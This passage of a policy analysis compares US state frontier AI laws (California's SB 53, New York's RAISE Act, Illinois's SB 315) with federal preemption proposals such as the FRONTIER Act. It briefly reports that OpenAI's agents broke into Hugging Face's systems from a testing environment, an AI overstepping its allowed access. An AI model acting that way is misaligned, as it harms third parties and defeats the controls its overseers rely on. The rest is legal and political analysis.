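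The release bar is a much better example of a limit, and Hochul removed it when she substituted California's text. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences between the two laws "minor but meaningful". Still, we don't know what Hochul would have done without SB 53. She might have vetoed the bill or written something weaker. California's law made it easier for her to remove the bar, but it may also have made it easier for her to sign any bill at all.

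The evidence from Massachusetts is weaker. Its bill, S. 2630, uses California's revenue threshold and 15-day deadline and leaves outside assessment optional. CSIS thinks SB 53 influenced these provisions, but Massachusetts had not enacted the bill by June 2026. Michigan's HB 4668 had not conformed to SB 53 by then. It would require audits and would cover some developers based on their computing spending, although it would let them decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS thinks the audit requirement may be dropped if the bill advances.

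According to CSIS, the resemblance may also have arisen because legislators heard the same objections from the same people and reached similar compromises without copying one another. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in the debates over each bill.

The common standard requires little that the leading companies had not already promised. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures the "minimum common denominator" and cites ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which the highest score for risk management maturity was 34 percent. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have forced it to do so. The three state laws would not have changed that, because none of them lets a state block a model's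 release for being too dangerous.

Supporters of the laws generally treat disclosure as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, finds that they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report with many contributors, explains that legislators may write bad rules if they act early but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose what they know about the risks. The report concludes that the law should not be the "final chapter", and that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information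 about serious incidents.

This is a good reason to start with disclosure, but only if companies disclose something useful. The incident definition is a problem because, if it excludes most near misses, legislators will receive few reports and may conclude that the risks are small.

### Why Utah's HB 286 failed

A state can start from the common template and still pass no law, as Utah did. HB 286, by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, set the usual thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to Utah's AI policy office within 15 days, as in California. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

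The bill would also have added its own requirement that large developers publish a child protection plan if their chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it. Combining frontier safety with child safety made political sense in 2026, when both parties were passing chatbot laws. Illinois's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, covered the same two subjects and also included audits.

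HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast reports. The bill died in the Senate.

If alignment with SB 53 had limited what Utah could pass, someone would have offered Fiefia a deal like Hochul's, in which he gave up the child protection plan and the right to sue and kept the parts that matched SB 53. The White House letter ruled out such a deal by opposing the whole bill, including the parts that large developers were already obeying in California. The Utah case is therefore evidence of the administration's influence over Republican legislators, but it shows little about whether a common text weakens stricter bills.

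The administration's pressure did not stop Illinois's AI bill. The bill's sponsor, Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threats against states with AI laws, telling a reporter that "we're pretty independent". ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) notes that Republicans there backed the bill too, and by mid-June there was no sign that the White House had sued any state or withheld money under the executive order. A letter to a Republican legislative leader had more effect than the order had on Democratic-controlled Illinois.

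### Twenty state privacy laws

State privacy law is a longer test, because states have been copying one another's statutes since 2021. California passed the first, the Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets residents see the data companies hold about them, delete it, and refuse its sale. Residents can sue over certain data breaches but not over other violations.

Most of the states that followed copied Virginia's text rather than California's. The Virginia act of 2021 gives consumers similar rights, but only the attorney general can enforce them, and a company that breaks the law has 30 days to fix the violation before the state can sue. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill. Industry lobbyists then promoted similar bills in other states.

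Industry has been almost completely successful in opposing a right to sue. None of the 20 states with a comprehensive privacy law gives consumers a general right to sue over violations. Vermont came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill with a limited right to sue, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it and the Senate failed to override the veto.

Built In names another early state law, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans. It lets individuals sue, and the lawsuits have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Texas and Washington later passed biometric laws but left enforcement to their attorneys general.

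States have varied the rest of the Virginia pattern more freely. Colorado and Connecticut, which passed laws soon after Virginia, made companies honor a signal that a person can set once in a browser to refuse data sales on every site. Both also let the automatic period for fixing violations expire. Maryland went further in 2024, limiting collection to the data a company reasonably needs to provide what the customer asked for and banning the sale of sensitive data. Other states required less. Iowa, for example, left out the right to correct data and gave companies 90 days to fix violations.

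In 2020 California voters approved a ballot measure that strengthened the state's already stricter law and created an agency to enforce it. That agency has since written the rules on automated decisions whose costs the state's economists estimated. The spread of Virginia's text did not lead California to weaken its law, but it left most Americans outside California with weaker rights than Californians have.

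The privacy laws therefore support both mechanisms, each for a different kind of rule. States kept adding consumer rights and company duties to a text that industry had approved, but they almost never gave people a new way to sue. Frontier AI law looks similar so far. States have added deadlines, registration and audits to SB 53, but no state has an operative rule that requires developers to hold back a dangerous model, and Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits under its act.

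A state's additions are more valuable in frontier AI law than in privacy law because they can also benefit people in other states. A company can deny people in Iowa a privacy right that it must give people in Maryland, but anyone can read a published audit of a frontier developer.

### When states add to the common text

Passing the first law does not guarantee that other states will copy it. California's privacy act came three years before Virginia's but had far fewer imitators. The bills that spread were the ones hesitant governors would sign, and SB 53 was the first frontier bill to meet that condition. The first law's wording still matters, because sponsors of later bills tend to keep the definitions they inherit. Industry can therefore gain more by narrowing a definition in the first law than by fighting an extra duty in a later one.

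Governors have had more influence than any working group. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 ended the attempt to regulate releases in California, and Hochul's rewrite ended it in New York. Pritzker could also have weakened SB 315, because the Illinois constitution lets a governor return a bill with proposed changes. Trade groups had asked him to veto the bill, but he signed it without changes.

The largest developers' positions may help explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 with its audits, so Pritzker could sign the strictest of the three laws with support from companies that would have to obey it. Hochul, by contrast, faced a bill that much of the industry opposed. This suggests that additions pass most easily when leading developers accept them, which gives supporters of audits more reason for hope than supporters of a release bar.

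Public incidents can change what governors and companies will accept. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, about a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Legislators had been proposing audits since 2024, so although the timing suggests a link, Mythos at most added to existing support. The vote also came before the incident that has drawn the most attention, in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

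That breach is more clearly connected to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on November 16. Bonta alleged that the company had failed to secure its testing environment, misled consumers about safety and withheld information from regulators. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major lab has identified. According to Rubio-Licht, Bonta's two main claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are general laws much older than SB 53. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called these arguments untested and said the breach showed why lawsuits aren't enough: "waiting until after the damage is done is a losing strategy". She wants rules for testing models, mandatory incident reports and outside audits.

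Newsom announced his proposal two days after Bonta sued. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that required developers to be able to shut their models down, and he now wants the state itself to have an emergency shutdown power. Hochul had raised the idea of a "kill switch" in September. Both governors had earlier kept the common standard lower, and both moved toward stricter rules within months of the breach. So far they have only made proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide whether to sign any bill that results from his proposal.

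## Whether alignment protects state laws from federal override

State laws can protect AI safety rules from a change in federal policy only if those laws remain in force after the change. If more states copy SB 53, its rules may become harder to remove, but every copy may also be exposed to the same lawsuit or act of Congress.

### Safety in numbers or a single target

Companies ask Congress to override state AI laws largely because those laws differ. The case for aligning them is that if a developer can publish one safety framework for California, New York and Illinois, members of Congress have less reason to step in.

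Copies of a law in other states also limit the effect of repealing it. If California repealed SB 53 in 2027, large developers would still have to publish a framework under New York's law, and Californians could read it.

If Congress does legislate, supporters of regulation would much rather it start from a text that three states have enacted than from something like the 2025 moratorium, which contained almost no federal rules.

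The case against alignment is that laws with the same wording have the same legal weaknesses. If the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment forbids states to make developers publish their views on catastrophic risk, the frameworks in California, New York and Illinois would all be invalid. If one state had required publication and another had let a court block dangerous releases, that ruling would have left the second law in force. A lower court could do less damage, because the three states belong to different federal appeals circuits and a ruling in one does not bind the others.

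A shared text also makes preemption easier to draft, because Congress has to describe the state laws it wants to displace and can describe three similar laws in a sentence. It can copy their duties into federal law, tell voters that the protections are still there, and bar the states from adding more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this objection to a House draft in June 2026, saying it took the current floor on state legislation and turned it into a federal ceiling.

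### An illustrative formula

The disagreement is mostly about one probability. Let c be the chance that a single event, such as an act of Congress or a Supreme Court ruling, removes every state law of a given kind. Let q be the chance that any one of the n laws is lost for its own reasons if that event does not happen, for example because its legislature repeals it. If those separate losses are independent, then:

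chance that all the laws are lost = c + (1 − c) × q^n

The table uses invented values, with q at 0.5 throughout.

| Scenario | Laws (n) | Common event (c) | Chance that all are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differing laws | 3 | 0.3 | 39% |
| Matching laws, alignment has no effect on c | 8 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Matching laws, alignment lowers c | 8 | 0.2 | 20% |
| Matching laws, alignment raises c | 8 | 0.5 | 50% |

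The first few extra copies of a law greatly reduce the risk that every copy fails, but later ones barely change it. If the common event doesn't happen, three laws all fail one time in eight, and eight laws all fail one time in 256. With eight laws, nearly all the remaining risk is c. In this example, going from three differing laws to eight matching ones lowers the risk only if alignment keeps c below about 0.385.

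The formula counts only the case in which every law is lost. That is reasonable for publication duties, because one surviving law can keep a developer's safety framework available to everyone. It works badly for chatbot rules, because a warning required in Oregon does not protect a child in Ohio. The assumption that the laws are lost independently is also optimistic. A well-funded lobbying campaign could persuade several legislatures in the same year, so the table may overstate how useful the copies are.

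Laws that survive are also worth little if the duties they impose are weak. At least one of the three differing laws survives about 61 percent of the time, and at least one of the eight matching laws survives about 80 percent of the time if alignment lowers c to 0.2. Alignment would then be a net loss if the matching laws had less than about 77 percent of the value of the differing ones. New York gave up its bar on dangerous releases to match California, and anyone who thinks the bar was most of the RAISE Act's value would consider that a bad trade whatever the federal government does.

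Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives an example of how little a surviving duty can require. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its risk practices in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail its competitors provide.

### The June draft and its three-year bar

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed. She said the cyber capability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her, so the differences between state laws may have had little to do with her decision.

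On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and would have set up licensed outside auditors. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it also covered whistleblowers. Bullock found that some of the transparency provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. The draft is good evidence that a common state text can become the starting point for federal law.

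It is also evidence for the opposing argument. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle "Federalization and Federal Resources", and Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call points out that the draft did not distinguish "federalization" from preemption. State legislatures would have lost the power to change the standards, though state attorneys general could still have enforced them.

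For three years, the draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The bar would then have expired unless Congress renewed it. The draft exempted general laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model's release. Some commentators thought the bar would affect only the three frontier laws and others like them. Bullock thinks a court would probably interpret it more broadly.

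Bullock's reasoning depends on the word "specifically" in the draft. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to compare it with similar wording in other statutes. Some federal statutes displace any state law "relating to" a subject. The federal law on spam email displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, which a court can mostly determine by reading the state law. Bullock expects courts to treat the draft's phrase as narrower than "relating to" but broader than "expressly", and to consider what a state law does in practice.

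The Supreme Court took that practical approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The Court struck down the sales ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Likewise, a state could not avoid the draft's bar by writing a rule about chatbots that a company could obey only by retraining its model.

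On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced California's law on training-data summaries, parts of Texas's AI act and even Colorado's replacement law of May 2026. It might also have displaced child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. Bullock cared more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when he expects the risks to be greater and harder to deny. He therefore judged the draft worse than no bill, even though he called its safety provisions the best anyone had proposed.

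He would have accepted a narrower trade, in which Congress replaced state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with strong federal ones. A federal agency could write detailed standards for auditors, which Illinois has no express power to do. This is a serious argument against relying on state laws alone as a hedge, because states may be unable to administer some of the protection that supporters want.

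### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. They put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, lists two more Democrats and two more Republicans as sponsors.

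The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines parts of all three state laws. It has California's definition of a catastrophic risk with small changes, New York's registration form and 72-hour deadline, and an annual audit very similar to Illinois's. It also goes further than any state law on several points.

| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
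| Who counts as a large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable only if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days in California, 72 hours in the others | 72 hours |
| Outside review | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | Annual audits, plus a licensed verifier at the largest developers |
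| Largest fines for safety-reporting violations | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | The Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict it |
| Whistleblower protections | California and Illinois | None |

The licensed verifiers would check whether a company kept its promises and, unlike Illinois's auditors, would also assess whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is vague, but a company could not satisfy its reviewer just by promising very little.

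In return, Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at "closely related" state statutes and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would stand.

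Section 9(b) is much narrower than the bar in the June draft. Other clauses would preserve general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had objected to the June draft, supported the bill after this change, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

This revision protected matching state laws less than differing ones. The sponsors kept preemption for the subjects on which three states had nearly the same law and largely dropped it for chatbots and automated decisions, where state laws vary more. If Congress had been concerned mainly about differences between laws, it should have done the reverse. The reasons were more likely political. Child-safety rules have powerful supporters, and the sponsors had a federal replacement ready only for frontier safety, partly because the states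 had already written it.

The narrower clause could also leave room for rules that the states gave up. Section 9(b) might not displace a law like New York's original release bar, because such a law would not require a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. Newsom's proposed power to shut down a model could survive for the same reason. A court might still find that either one interfered with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers. A state also could not avoid the clause by requiring developers to get outside approval before a release. But Section 9(b) matches the common text far more closely than it matches the stricter earlier bills.

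### How a federal standard could weaken later

State laws are a hedge against changes in federal policy, and the FRONTIER Act would let that policy change in several ways without another vote in Congress. The Commerce Department could use regulation to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The bill requires the department to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk. An administration that saw little risk could still exempt many developers, and the bar on state rules would still protect those companies.

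Courts could produce a similar gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, warns that the sponsors did not tie preemption to the federal duties that are supposed to replace state law. Courts often strike down only the unconstitutional part of a statute and keep the rest. The essay argues that if a company persuaded a court that the federal publication duties violated the First Amendment, the bar on state laws would remain permanently without those duties. It proposes adding one sentence to link preemption to the duties.

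That sentence would restore the states' power to regulate but might not save their current laws, because a First Amendment ruling against a federal duty to publish a safety framework would threaten the same duty in California, New York and Illinois. States would have had a better fallback if one of them had kept a different kind of law.

State attorneys general would still provide some protection against federal inaction. They could opt in to receive incident reports and then sue developers for federal penalties, even if the federal government chose not to. But a state would have to pause its case if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, and a weak federal settlement could then end the matter. The opt-in would also depend on regulations that a reluctant Commerce Department could be slow to write. Only the U.S. attorney general could go to court to enforce an emergency order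 against a dangerous model.

### Trahan's floor and the meaning of "more protective"

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced the bar with what she calls "floor preemption". The federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast noted in late November that she had not yet released the full text.

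Her outline therefore doesn't specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective. If the final text doesn't either, judges will decide the question in cases where a developer sues to block a state law or raises preemption as a defense. Congress could instead give the decision to a federal agency, as it did in its 1999 financial privacy law. Federal health privacy rules, by contrast, define what makes a state law "more stringent", which gives judges a firmer standard to apply.

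Letting the Commerce Department decide would largely defeat the purpose of a hedge, because the administration would be judging the very laws that states wanted to protect from it. Courts are more independent but slower, and a developer would not know which incident rules applied to it until the case ended.

The method of comparison matters as much as who judges. If a court compared SB 53 as a whole with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, California would probably lose, because its law allows more time to report an incident, counts fewer events as incidents and requires no audits. Its whistleblower protections might be overridden along with the rest. If the court compared one provision at a time, California would lose its 15-day deadline but keep the whistleblower protections, which have no federal counterpart.

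Some comparisons would have no clear answer. New York can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, while the federal bill allows $1 million a day, so New York's maximum is higher for a two-day violation but lower for a week-long one. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and little spending on AI development could be a large developer under state law but not under the federal bill. California's framework duty, though weaker, would then be the only one that applied to it.

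A floor would displace more of the current state laws than the name suggests. If Trahan keeps the July bill's main duties, the federal standard will be stricter than the common state text on most points and will displace the matching state provisions together. States would keep the power to go further. Illinois could add a new audit duty in 2028, or California could enact Newsom's proposals, without asking Congress.

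Under a federal floor, frontier developers would face different state rules only where states added to the federal minimum. This partly answers an objection companies might raise, that a floor leaves them with the patchwork they have now. States could keep the remaining compliance costs down by adding the same requirements, so alignment would still be useful after a federal law passed.

### The Colorado lawsuits

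Opponents of state AI laws have also gone to court. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 consequential-decision law, but the state replaced the law before any judge had ruled. (The department's case is an exception to ABC News's report that, as of mid-June, there was no sign of a federal lawsuit against a state under the executive order.)

The lawsuits therefore produced no precedent for use against other states. Even a victory over Colorado might not have affected the frontier laws. Colorado's 2024 act centered on a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 contain no such duty, so a ruling that it was too vague or conflicted with federal civil rights law would not have affected them. They would have been in much more danger from a ruling that a state may not force developers to describe the risks of their systems, because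 they mostly require such descriptions.

Colorado's retreat still shows how a state law can disappear without the common event in the formula. Opponents got a lighter law without winning a judgment, although the lawsuits were only part of the pressure, because businesses had complained about the act for two years. According to Broadband Breakfast, EPIC said that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". If Virginia and Connecticut had enacted copies of the original, Colorado's rewrite would have left theirs in place.

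### The FTC's proposed statement

The Federal Trade Commission argues that a federal law already in force displaces some state rules. In July 2026 it sought comment on a policy statement that used a law like Colorado's 2024 act as the example. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

Executive Order 14365 had told the commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The reasoning is roughly that if a state makes a company alter accurate answers to avoid a discriminatory result, the company may be deceiving its customers. EPIC replied on July 31 that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The commission could adopt the statement anyway, but no state would have to stop enforcing its law.

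This theory applies poorly to the frontier laws, because a developer can publish a framework, report an incident and hire an auditor without changing its model's truthful answers or misleading a customer. SB 53 even prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, which are similar to the deceptive claims the FTC polices.

A federal frontier AI statute could strengthen the argument for implied preemption. A court would then have a detailed federal scheme to compare with state law, and developers could argue that a state duty obstructed that scheme even if the statute did not expressly displace the duty. A clause stating that Congress intends stricter state laws to stand would make this argument much harder to win.

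### What the 2026 elections change

The elections probably did more than any state amendment to reduce the chance of a federal ceiling in the next two years. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. From January 2027, a bill that simply removed state AI laws would need substantial Democratic support in both chambers.

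Democratic control does not rule out preemption, though. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors in July were Democrats, and that month's version would have displaced the main state frontier laws. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, wanted Congress to finish the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports him saying that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. A future compromise could again offer supporters of regulation strong federal duties in exchange for limits on the states.

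Democrats also lack the votes to enact a floor on their own. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so they would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Before 2029, a floor would probably become law only if he was willing to sign it, and he asked for the opposite in his March 2026 framework.

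For the next two years, then, each side can block the other's bill more easily than it can pass its own. A deadlock would leave the current state laws in force. None of the speakers on the December 1 panel predicted a comprehensive law soon. Keith reports that Schruers of CCIA expected some federal movement but doubted it would be comprehensive, and that Butler of EPIC did not expect the president to sign a bill within a year.

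The outgoing Republican House could still act before January 3. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the House could vote on a combined package in December. But by late November, his Democratic partner was rewriting the preemption clause. The bill will expire if this Congress doesn't pass it, and Trahan or someone else will have to reintroduce it.

Congress may also have trouble organizing its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they want to keep their authority over AI. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has members from both parties and plans to help write bills. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, which gives members a reason to pass something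 but no guidance on whether to leave room for the states.

The state results may matter for longer. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states could now copy the frontier laws, and more attorneys general might opt in to enforce a federal frontier law. But if every new state law comes from a Democratic state, a later Republican Congress may find it easy to override them all.

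A law in a Republican state would therefore add more protection than another law in a Democratic state. But even if Fiefia's frontier bill passed in Utah, Section 9(b) as introduced could displace most of it. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could keep any of the bill's provisions that were stricter than federal law.
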